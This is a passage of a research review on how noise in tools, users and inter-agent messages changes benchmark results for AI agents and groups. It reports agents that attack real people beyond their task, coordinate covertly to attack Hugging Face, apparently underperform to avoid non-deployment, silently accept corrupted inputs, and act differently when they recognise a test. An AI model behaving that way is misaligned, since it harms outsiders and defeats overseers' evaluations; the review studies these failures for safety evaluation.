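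Differences between runs have more ways to spread in a group of agents, because each agent's text enters the others' prompts. The group can also absorb these differences, for example when a majority outvotes one unusual answer. The variation among coding agents is therefore no substitute for measuring the group itself.

### pass@1 and pass^k

An average score does not show whether an agent succeeds consistently. Bjarnason and colleagues use three measures:

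- pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If an agent solves a task in c of m runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. An agent that solves a task in 6 of 10 runs has a pass@1 of 60% on it. Its pass@5 is 100%, because any five of those runs include at least one success, but its pass^5 is only 6/252, or 2.4%.

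| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If every task were equally difficult for DeepSWE-preview, its pass@1 of 34.4% would imply a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together, which means the model solved some tasks fairly reliably and others hardly ever.

The same measures work for groups if an evaluator defines success, for instance as a lake that lasts twelve months. Suppose one group always sustains half of the lakes in a test and always ruins the other half, while a second group has an even chance of sustaining each one. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass^5 of 50% and the second about 3%. Environment noise could turn the first group into the second without changing the average score.

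### Hardware and resource limits

Small numerical differences between machines can add up in a large experiment. The grid experiment made about a billion calls to the models, so De Nobili used the same type of graphics processor for all the final runs.

Agents that run software also depend on the available memory and processing power. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Anthropic reported a gap of 6 percentage points between resource settings, as large as the widest gap between identical runs in the 60,000-attempt study. Repeating an evaluation averages out chance differences between runs, but not the effect of a tight memory limit, which can lower the score in every run.

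Resource limits can also distort a test of environment noise. When tools fail at random, agents retry, so their runs take longer and may use more memory. If the noisy runs have the same limits as the clean ones, more of them may hit those limits before the agents finish. Part of the apparent effect of noise would then come from the limits. Evaluators can check for this by recording why each run ended.

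## How far do benchmark scores move when tools, users or teammates are unreliable?

Researchers have also added controlled faults to existing benchmarks of practical work, such as customer service or financial analysis. Most of these tests involve a single agent with tools and sometimes a simulated user. The user is part of the agent's environment, so confused instructions are environmental noise, just as failed tool calls are.

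Single-agent tests leave much unknown about groups, where a teammate might catch an error or pass it on to everyone else. A lone agent also has nobody to cooperate with or defect against, so these tests cannot show whether noise moves a group from one regime to another.

### Noise chosen to do damage

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted the problems they found in logs of real interactions into user noise and tool noise. User noise includes ambiguous, contradictory or redundant instructions and changes of topic. Tool noise includes failed calls and results that are incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded with irrelevant material.

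A language model adds the noise by rewriting a user's message or a tool's result, x, according to a prompt, θ. Wang and colleagues revised the prompt repeatedly to find the one that did most harm to a strong reference agent, A:

θ* = arg max L(A, G(x; θ)), provided the task remains solvable.

Here G(x; θ) is the rewritten text and L is the agent's loss of performance. The same prompt was then used for every model. This makes the comparison fair, but noise chosen because it is harmful may lower scores more than ordinary faults would.

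The study covered 25 model configurations, including some models with "thinking" (written reasoning before each action) both on and off. The table shows success rates on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, averaged over four runs.

| Model | No noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 87% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| GLM-4.6, thinking | 75% | 68% | 56% |
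| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, thinking | 73% | 65% | 57% |
| o3, thinking | 70% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 50% | 30% |
| Average of all 25 | 64% | 56% | 42% |

Tool noise changed which model came first in all three sets of tasks. In one set, Qwen3-Max was 6 points ahead of GPT-5.2 without noise and 5 points behind with it, a swing more than three times its run-to-run standard error. In another, VitaBench, the new leader was ahead by only one point. Across all the tasks and both kinds of noise, scores fell by an average of 20.8% of their original value.

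Wang and colleagues suggest that tool noise does more harm than user noise because a model can often guess what a confused user meant but cannot work out what a failed database query would have returned. Failed calls were the most damaging type of tool noise, and contradictory instructions were the most damaging type of user noise.

The paper's scores only partly support its other conclusion, that thinking models are less robust in most scenarios. Of the eight models tested with and without thinking on τ²-bench, six lost a smaller share of their score to tool noise with thinking on. In the search tasks, however, thinking models lost a larger share on average.

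### Where the fault occurs

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, edited one part of a task at a time, which was either the user's request, the procedures to follow, the context carried over from earlier work, or the description of the tools. Each edit removed necessary information, added irrelevant information, or introduced an error, so there were 12 kinds of fault in all. A second language model checked that each edited task still had a solution. If an edit removed something essential, the agent could recover it by asking the simulated user.

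Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once without a fault and once with each of the twelve faults. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon covers work across several software applications, and grades each task as pass or fail.

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, faults | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
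| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 24.0 | 16.4 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 24.0 | 18.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |

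The ranking changed considerably on APEX-Agents, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash dropped from first to seventh, but hardly at all on Toolathlon.

Each clean score comes from only 25 runs, so its standard error can be as large as 10 points. Chance could therefore explain DeepSeek-V4-Flash's narrow lead, but not its 41-point fall. Kimi-K3's one-point fall on APEX-Agents is weak evidence that the model is robust, because chance variation in the clean score could hide a real decline.

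Every run in the second condition contains a fault, but most tasks in real use might not. If a share q of tasks contained a fault, a model's expected score would be (1 − q) × clean score + q × score with faults. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.6-Sol would overtake DeepSeek-V4-Flash if more than about 7% of tasks contained a fault.

The most damaging fault also depended on the benchmark. Among the five models with detailed results, faulty procedures did the most harm on APEX-Agents, and missing information in the user's request did the most harm on Toolathlon. Hunyuan-3-High lost successes on 21% of 19 tasks when tool descriptions were false, compared with 5% of 19 when tools were missing. The difference is only three tasks, but Xu and colleagues give a plausible explanation: a call to a missing tool produces an error message, while a misdescribed tool still runs.

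### Recovering from a failed tool

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested that distinction with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks that require chains of calls to simulated tools. In an explicit fault, the tool returns an error message, while in an implicit one it returns a normal-looking result with wrong contents. Either kind can be temporary, so that trying again works, or permanent. ToolMaze fixes each false response in advance, so every model receives the same one. When several tools could do the same job, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first.

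The table gives success rates for four of the nine models. The last column is for agents whose instructions warned them that tools might fail and suggested how to recover.

| Model | No faults | Faults | Faults, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 21.9% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3% | 26.4% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 31.2% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 31.1% | 40.8% |

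A different model leads in each column, so even a simple warning can change which model looks most robust. The warning hardly affected scores when there were no faults.

Even with the warning, the nine models recovered far less often from implicit faults, which came without an error message, than from explicit ones. On average, they recovered from 81% of explicit temporary faults but only 28% of implicit ones. For permanent faults, the figures were 38% and 18%. Recovery could mean trying again, using another tool, or stopping when the task had become impossible.

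ReliabilityBench (Gupta, 2026) combines reworded requests with the kinds of faults that occur in working software. According to Xu and colleagues, these faults include timeouts, partial responses, outdated data and changes in data format.

### Several disturbances at once

Real disturbances may occur together. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) introduces a game in which an agent must find three keys on a grid and leave through a door. The agent sees only nearby squares, and sometimes sees them incorrectly. Moves can fail, hazards spread, and the rules change during play. The agent can spend energy to see further or reveal hidden squares.

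| Model | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The best model varied with grid size, but each score comes from 50 games. The gap between two leading models has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so chance could explain the changes in rank. Every game included all the disturbances, so the results also do not show how much noise lowered the scores.

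Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then varied one disturbance at a time and found that moderate noise sometimes improved results. This evidence is even weaker because they ran only five games per setting.

### Giving up, looping and inventing results

A lower score can mean that agents do the same things less accurately or that they start doing something different, such as repeating a failed call or making up a missing value. The main comparison in *AgentNoiseBench* measures only success, so it does not show which happened. Wang and colleagues also read some of the models' reasoning and describe thinking models that mistook noise for an important clue and built an elaborate argument around it, but they do not count how often this happened.

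Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task when a fault was present, after succeeding at the same task without one. In 13 of them, the agent's first visible error was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later work. In others, it invented an identifier, wrote faulty code, left out a requirement or reversed a judgement. It gave up only once. The agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong in 27 of the 30 runs, and it did not suspect that its input had been altered in any of the 30.

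These cases may not be typical. Only ten come from APEX-Agents, where scores fell 41 points over 300 runs. A fall that large implies far more than ten lost successes, unless most of it was lost partial credit. All the cases are failures, so we cannot tell from them how often an agent noticed a fault and recovered.

When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded despite a fault, it used 73% more tokens on average than when it succeeded without one, but the median hardly changed. A few very long runs accounted for the increase, and in some of them the model appeared to be looping.

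ToolMaze has a measure of wasted effort, the recovery cost. If c is the number of tool calls an agent makes after the fault and c* is the fewest it could have made, a successful run costs

1 − c* / max(c, c*).

An agent that needed four calls and made eight has a cost of 0.5. Zhu and colleagues attribute high costs to futile trial and error, but every failed run gets a cost of 1, whether the agent quit at once or repeated a useless call until it reached the step limit.

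In the grid game, the models differed in how they dealt with uncertainty. GPT-5 mini spent more of its early moves gathering information than the other leading models did, and it finished its successful games in the fewest steps. Qwen3 relied mostly on trial and error and soon ran low on energy. All the models faced the same disturbances, so these differences do not show that noise changed any model's approach.

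### Teams with a faulty member

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested teams of agents that write code, solve maths problems, translate, and judge the quality of texts. They made one member of each team unreliable in one of two ways. AutoTransform rewrites the agent's instructions so that it makes subtle mistakes while appearing to do its job. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and inserts errors into its messages, by default in 20% of the lines of each.

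The teams used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and had one of three structures. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, the agents discuss the work as equals. In a hierarchical team, some agents discuss the work and another oversees them.

| Structure | Systems tested | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |
| Flat | Camel, SPP | 10.5% |
| Linear | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |

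This comparison measures only the fall in scores. The structures ranked in the same order for both models and both ways of introducing errors, but the sizes of the falls are less certain. The paper's conclusion gives falls of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams, which do not match the 5.5% in its results. The tasks also differed between structures. SPP and Self-collaboration did only the coding tasks, where errors did the most harm, while both hierarchical systems did all four kinds of task.

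Some teams did better with errors than without them. In one example, an agent noticed an inserted bug and asked for a correction, and its teammate fixed both that bug and an older one nobody had mentioned. In a debating team, a striking error could also interrupt a repetitive discussion. Scores fell further when more messages contained errors, but putting more errors in each message sometimes helped, because other agents then noticed them.

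Huang and colleagues also improved the weaker teams by telling every agent to challenge doubtful work and adding an inspector to check all messages. Self-collaboration's coding score had fallen from 76.2 to 43.3 with AutoTransform, and these changes brought it back to 75.0. The changes did not lower its score when no agents were faulty.

### When messages go missing

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted the messages between agents without changing the agents themselves. A message could disappear, arrive too late, lose part of its contents, or carry wrong or outdated information. The agent teams attempted 100 tasks, including web administration and software repair, using three models.

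In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence, and a fourth agent makes the decision. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor instructs the worker, checks its evidence and makes the decision. The "flat" team is the sequential team with an extra connection that sends the worker's evidence directly to the agent that decides.

With faults, the flat team succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential team in 3.3% and the hierarchical team in 3.2%. Hierarchical teams coped best in the earlier study by Huang and colleagues, who credit a senior agent that sees several versions of an answer. The supervisor in this test sees only one worker's evidence. Both results therefore fit the idea that a team copes better when the same information can reach the decision by more than one route.

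The flat team's extra route helped only once the evidence existed. When the worker's final message was lost, the flat team's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential team's, but the difference was less than one point when the original request or a tool's result was lost. Switching to the flat team rescued 19–27% of the failed runs, while switching to a different model rescued at most 4.5%.

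The other two teams failed almost completely, partly because of how the test was designed. Deleting the only copy of the evidence left them with nothing to base a decision on. The scoring could also require complete evidence, and one run failed even though its answer was correct.

Some teams found the missing information again. In the web administration tasks, sequential and hierarchical teams using one of the models lost a tool's result in 110 runs. The agents later obtained another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The 28 runs in which they did not obtain another table all failed.

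Zhou and colleagues also recorded whether there was any warning sign before a run failed. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% had no immediate warning sign. The share was 76.2% when part of a message's contents was missing, and zero when the final message disappeared or missed its deadline. Faults were easiest to miss when the result still looked normal, as with a single agent and its tools.

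The agents in both team studies shared a goal. Neither study tested whether a lost message would set off repeated retaliation between agents with competing interests, as a flipped move can between two tit-for-tat players.

### Training agents with unreliable tools

Sticky actions and random starting positions make game-playing agents respond to what they see. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents that work with a simulated user and tools. Its method, NoisyAgent, has the model attempt each training task 64 times and adds noise to at most half of the attempts. Training starts without noise, and the method makes the noise more frequent and severe once the model's success rate with noise is within five percentage points of its rate without it.

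Each attempt earns a reward r, and the training strengthens the behaviour behind attempts that did better than average. The size of the adjustment depends on

(r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. NoisyAgent calculates these separately for attempts with and without noise. Suppose that 60% of clean attempts succeed and 20% of noisy ones do. A success then counts for 0.8 in the clean group and 2.0 in the noisy group. With a single average, every success would count the same, and the training would give an agent no extra credit for succeeding in harder conditions.

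The table compares NoisyAgent with GSPO, the method it builds on. Each figure is the unweighted average success rate across six areas, including retail, air travel and food delivery. The noisy tests come from AgentNoiseBench.

| Model and training | Clean tests | Noisy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSPO | 28.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, NoisyAgent | 29.9% | 25.9% |
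| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, GSPO | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, NoisyAgent | 37.7% | 32.1% |

Scores on the clean tests rose slightly in all six areas for both models, and scores on the noisy tests rose more.

Too much noise made training less effective. After training with the full method, Qwen3-8B scored 22.3% on the food-delivery tests without noise and 21.5% with it. When every training attempt was noisy, it scored 14.8% and 13.3%, little better than before training (13.8% and 11.8%).

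The training also changed how often the agent called tools. In the retail tests, untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 7.1 tool calls per task without noise and 13.9 with it. With noise, the average was 13.7 after GSPO training and 11.4 after NoisyAgent training. Chen and colleagues interpret the NoisyAgent reduction as fewer redundant calls, although the count alone does not show which calls the agent dropped.

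The training noise closely resembled the test noise. In both, users gave ambiguous or contradictory instructions, and tools failed or returned misleading output. The results therefore don't show how well the training prepares an agent for other faults, such as an unreliable teammate.

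## What can a clean sandbox result tell us about deployment?

Suppose five agents keep the fish in GovSim's lake from dying out in every sandbox run, and a developer wants them to manage a real fishery, where nets tear and surveys miscount the fish. The developer might reason that the agents will behave well there too, since the real fishery differs from the sandbox mainly in being noisier.

The second premise can be wrong. Simulated pricing agents stopped colluding when they met unfamiliar partners, even in the same deterministic market. Models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two Anthropic models and saw no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research. It called this "not sufficient" to conclude that models would never do so in real conditions. It had tested only a limited number of scenarios,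 and the models might have known they were being evaluated.

Even if noise is the only difference between the sandbox and deployment, a clean sandbox result only sometimes predicts behavior in deployment, depending on how often disturbances occur and how their effects grow.

### When disturbances are rare

Suppose a run has k points at which something could go wrong, such as a catch or a message, and each goes wrong with probability q, independently of the others. The whole run then stays undisturbed with probability (1 − q)^k, and an undisturbed run is the same as a clean one. If the agents succeed in a share p of clean runs, their success rate with noise, P, must lie between two limits:

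(1 − q)^k × p ≤ P ≤ (1 − q)^k × p + 1 − (1 − q)^k.

P is at its lower limit if every disturbed run fails and at its upper limit if every disturbed run succeeds. The table gives the lower limit for a group that never fails without noise. Five fishers make 60 catches in a twelve-month run, and a larger group or a longer run could easily involve 600.

| Chance of a disturbance at each point | 60 points | 600 points |
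|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 55% |
| 1% | 55% | 0.2% |

A perfect record in the clean sandbox is therefore strong evidence about deployment if a typical deployment run has no disturbances, but it guarantees almost nothing if most runs have several. The limits also assume that agents follow the same policies in the sandbox and in deployment. However, telling agents that mistakes happen could change their behaviour before any mistake occurs.

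A failure in a clean sandbox is more informative about deployment than a success. If a run has 60 points where a disturbance can occur, each with a 1% chance, a group that always succeeds in the sandbox might still fail in 45% of noisy runs, which is far too often if a failure is dangerous. But a dangerous behaviour that appears in 60% of clean runs must appear in at least 33% of noisy ones, which is enough to justify delaying a release.

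A short test may contain no disturbance even when the evaluator adds noise. For example, two tit-for-tat players may get through a few rounds without one. Short tests are common. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language-model agents in 1,072 simulated scenarios of at most four turns each, and also ran 180 of them with up to ten turns.

### When small errors grow

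If every step is slightly disturbed, as when fish regrow at a different rate each month, q is 1 and the limits are uninformative. The developer then has to assume that behaviour changes smoothly as noise increases. If noise of size σ can lower the success rate p measured in a clean test by at most Kσ, the rate in deployment is at least p − Kσ. The clean test gives no information about K.

K can be very large. For example, five agents might each catch ten tons every month, whatever the stock. If the lake starts ten kilograms short of its 100 tons, the shortfall doubles every month and the lake collapses in month 14, so the agents still get their full catch throughout a twelve-month test. If it starts 100 kilograms short, it collapses in month 10. The test would therefore record complete success in the first case and complete failure in the second.

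There may also be a threshold between the noise level in the sandbox and the level in the real world. In one of the opinion models, consensus collapses once the chance of each kind of misreading passes 1/6, and good results at 5% and 10% would not reveal this. Good results at both ends of a range also don't guarantee good results in between, since some pairs of learning agents earned less with a little noise than with none or with a lot.

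### Failures that noise would remove

A clean sandbox result can also make a group look permanently stuck when noise would get it moving again. Two tit-for-tat players that both begin by defecting will defect forever in a deterministic game, earning 1 point each per round. Occasional flips would raise their long-run average to 2.25. In Axelrod's model, noise likewise restarts change in a patchwork of cultures that would otherwise stay fixed.

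A flawed test can also make the agents look flawed. In a guide to designing test environments, Gerson and Aditya describe a test in which a model reads that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50% in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 scored at or below 50% in 60.5% of runs, and seemed to be underperforming deliberately to protect itself. After they clarified what the user wanted, the figure fell to 4.2%, and the figure for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to zero. The models had apparently misunderstood the instructions.

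This example involves ambiguity rather than noise, but it shows a weakness of fixed tests. If every run contains the same misleading sentence, more runs make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Varying the wording between runs would have given the evaluators a chance to notice the problem.

### What a controlled replay can measure

Keeping most of the environment fixed is still the best way to find out what one part of it does. UK AISI used this approach to investigate an incident in its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, when agents took unsanctioned and potentially harmful actions against real people and organisations outside the test. It found these actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the ten involved Claude Mythos 5, which ran 43 times, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a test with five runs of Claude Mythos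 5 would have missed the behaviour 31% of the time.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment that resumed the most serious run from just before the attack, this time in a simulation without internet access. The model was working from a written summary of its earlier actions, so the researchers could edit the facts in that summary and leave the rest of the history unchanged. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person unconnected to the test.

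When asked directly after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly prohibited attacking, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition therefore changed its behaviour far more than facts about the victim did, which the original incident alone could not have shown.

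The replay was controlled but not deterministic, because another model wrote the tools' responses after each restart, so the researchers compared rates over many runs. Evaluators could study noise the same way, by restarting a group of agents from the same point with and without one lost message.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether other models would attempt similar attacks. The table gives the share of runs in which each model took the final step of an attack, and the main reason models gave in their reasoning for stopping earlier.

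| Model | Took the final step | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
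| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring because an obstacle that stops an agent on most days may occasionally be missing in a noisier world. The models' stated reasons are only rough evidence, since many runs contained several reasons and a model's written reasoning may not reflect why it acted.

### Comparing many conditions at once

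Evaluators can isolate causes without fixing everything else if they vary each feature at random and independently. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, did this with 12 features of a test, such as threats to replace the AI, human oversight and the amount of irrelevant material. They collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 environments and fitted the formula

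P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − … − c₁₂)),

where b sets the baseline for each model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature's current setting. These effects multiply the odds, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. An evaluator could include message loss or tool failure as further features, although this formula would miss a threshold unless it had separate terms for different noise levels.

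*Propensity Inference* also warns against circular analysis. Suppose an evaluator keeps adjusting a clean world until agents misbehave, then adds noise and finds that they misbehave less. Some of the decline may be due to chance, because the evaluator selected a world where the failure rate happened to be unusually high. To avoid this, the researchers tested their adjustments on random combinations of features rather than the combination they expected to produce the most failures.

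Comparisons between models require controlled test conditions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that changing only the scaffold on a coding benchmark altered GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. It also found that some companies that host models return errors or incomplete answers. If each model faces different random faults, a ranking may partly reflect which hosting company had more faults during the test.

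### Proving that a failure is possible

A deterministic environment is especially useful for finding failures too rare to appear in a few runs. In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) propose searching through what a model might write at each step, down to a chosen probability cutoff. Their program, BOA, prioritizes paths that look likely to become unsafe. It reports a safety score, which is the probability of the safe paths divided by the probability of all paths above the cutoff.

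An unsafe path found this way proves that the agent can fail. If a search covered every path above the likelihood cutoff and found no unsafe ones, it would rule out any failure above that likelihood in the tested world. In practice there are too many paths to search them all, so BOA explores as many as it can within a time limit.

The method treats a tool's response as fixed once the model has called it. If the search finds an unsafe path, that path remains possible in a noisy environment as long as the tools still sometimes give the responses that led to it. But a search that finds no unsafe path has not covered what the agent would do after other responses. If each of 20 tool calls could have three results, there would be about 3.5 billion sequences to consider.

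### Making the real world more predictable

Developers could try to make deployment more like the test instead of making tests noisier. Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that services for AI agents should be deterministic. They call a service deterministic if it gives stable answers to the same request, ranks results faithfully, responds within a stated time, and lets agents check its answers against an independent source.

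If each step goes right with probability δ, a task with k steps succeeds with probability δ^k. An agent that has to find a supplier, compare prices, ask about changes, negotiate, pay and check the delivery has six steps, so a 90% chance at each step gives only a 53% chance overall. Ding and Wang assume that any fault ruins the task, so this is the lower limit from the earlier formula, with δ = 1 − q and an agent that always succeeds in the clean sandbox.

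They conclude that improving the environment brings exponential gains and improving the agent's robustness brings linear ones at best. Their own formula for retries suggests otherwise. With r attempts per step, the success rate is

[1 − (1 − δ)^r]^k,

so a second attempt at each step raises 53% to 94%. Ding and Wang reply that time, cost and limits on requests leave little room for retries. A more serious problem is that an agent retries only if it notices the fault, and agents in ToolMaze often failed to notice wrong results that looked normal.

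Stability alone would not solve that problem. As Ding and Wang note, a service can return the same wrong answer every time, which makes δ zero. They also acknowledge that their evidence is strongest for platforms where businesses find suppliers, a market where their employer, Alibaba, operates.

More predictable services would make clean tests more relevant and would probably help agents complete long tasks, but other agents would still be unpredictable. A group that depends on there being no errors, such as a pair of tit-for-tat players, also remains fragile however rare errors become.

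### What an open environment can reveal

A simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. This matters most for groups, since agents may affect each other in ways that nobody planned. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through software they shared, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the independent evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents could not have joined together in a simulation that gave each one a completely separate world.

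Flaws in the tasks contributed to the cheating. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and METR's investigators found that agents with impossible tasks usually started the search for a way to cheat. A benchmark with only solvable tasks might have shown nothing unusual.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but these do not amount to 1,300 independent tests. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. If the outcomes of any two agents in the same run have correlation ρ, an average over m agents is only as precise as an average over

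m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With 1,200 agents and an illustrative ρ of 0.1, that is about ten. For the question of whether such a group would form at all, the incident is a single observation. Some agents had set up another message board five hours before the main one, and it never became as important, so a second run might have developed quite differently.

A simulation can still help explain what happened. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced four kinds of behaviour from the incident, using one real agent at a time and, where needed, programs that imitated its peers. The researchers ran each of the four environments 64 times. Agents rarely asked their peers for help, but did so much more often after the researchers added a line to the instructions saying that the model had been trained to collaborate.

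Slocum and colleagues say they reproduced these behaviours only because they knew what to look for. They also warn that their simple environments may exaggerate the behaviours, because agents with fewer options may concentrate on those that remain. The reproduction therefore shows that the behaviours are possible and helps identify what encourages them, but its rates are poor estimates of how often they would occur in a real system.

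Open environments have a serious drawback, since mistakes can affect people who never agreed to take part. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access in the tests that led to its incident. This was standard practice in its cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is. The incident caused no real-world harm, but UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

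### Does a tidy world give the test away?

In many simulations, tools always work, nobody interrupts, and every document is relevant. A model might infer from this that it is being tested. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated workplace, has a separate category for reasoning about how the simulation runs, such as a remark that time passes very slowly between calls.

Recognising a simulation can bias results in either direction. Järviniemi and colleagues explain that a model may act more recklessly if it thinks its targets are simulated, and more cautiously if it thinks someone is testing its alignment. In their 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models considered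 this much more often and attacked much less. The researchers could not tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

These figures show that models often recognise simulations, but not that they do so because the simulations are tidy. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, agents that suspected a test most often thought it was checking whether they would invent data when a task was impossible. One agent reasoned that a broken connection was part of a benchmark, so adding faults could make a simulation more suspicious. Another model occasionally warned other agents that parts of the environment looked simulated, so one agent's suspicion could change how a whole group behaves.

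Two studies come closer to testing realism itself. *Propensity Inference* varied the amount of irrelevant material in each scenario, but the largest effects on misbehaviour came from other features, such as giving the model a goal or telling it to act independently. This is evidence against a large effect of clutter, though unpredictable faults may have a different effect. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated runs that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data.

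The idea that random faults would make models less likely to recognise a test is still a conjecture. An evaluator could check it by running the same scenario with and without faults and recording how the agents behave and how often they mention a test. Behaviour matters more than recognition, because during the real incident OpenAI's agents attacked real systems even though they knew they were working on a benchmark.

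### Adding uncertainty in stages

Evaluators can move from a deterministic world towards the open internet in stages, first adding one kind of disturbance, then combining several, and finally allowing limited contact with real systems under close supervision. If the agents' behaviour changes at some stage, the evaluator knows which addition to examine first.

The best evidence for part of this approach comes from robotics. In domain randomisation, developers randomly vary simulator properties such as friction or lighting so that a robot cannot rely on one exact version of the world. Ding and Wang, who favour real environments over simulated ones, acknowledge that this has worked for robot hands manipulating objects and for four-legged robots on difficult ground. They object that a simulator still produces only situations its designers anticipated.

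This approach is less certain to work for groups of language-model agents. Friction stays within a known range, but agents can respond to a fault by inventing a plan, blaming a partner or recruiting help. Two disturbances may also be harmless separately but harmful together. For example, if a message can travel by two routes, a group may pass tests in which either route fails but collapse when both do.

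## How should an evaluation be run if noise matters?

Suppose an evaluator adds one kind of noise to the fishery. The lake still starts with 100 tons of fish, and the remaining fish usually double each month, but with probability q the month is bad and they multiply by only 1.5. Three groups of five agents follow simple rules. Each agent takes ten tons a month in the ten-ton group and eight in the eight-ton group. The cautious group always leaves 50 tons in the lake and shares the rest.

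Without noise, all three groups keep the lake alive. The ten-ton group and the cautious group each catch 600 tons in twelve months, and the eight-ton group catches 480. The table gives the calculated chance that the lake survives all twelve months.

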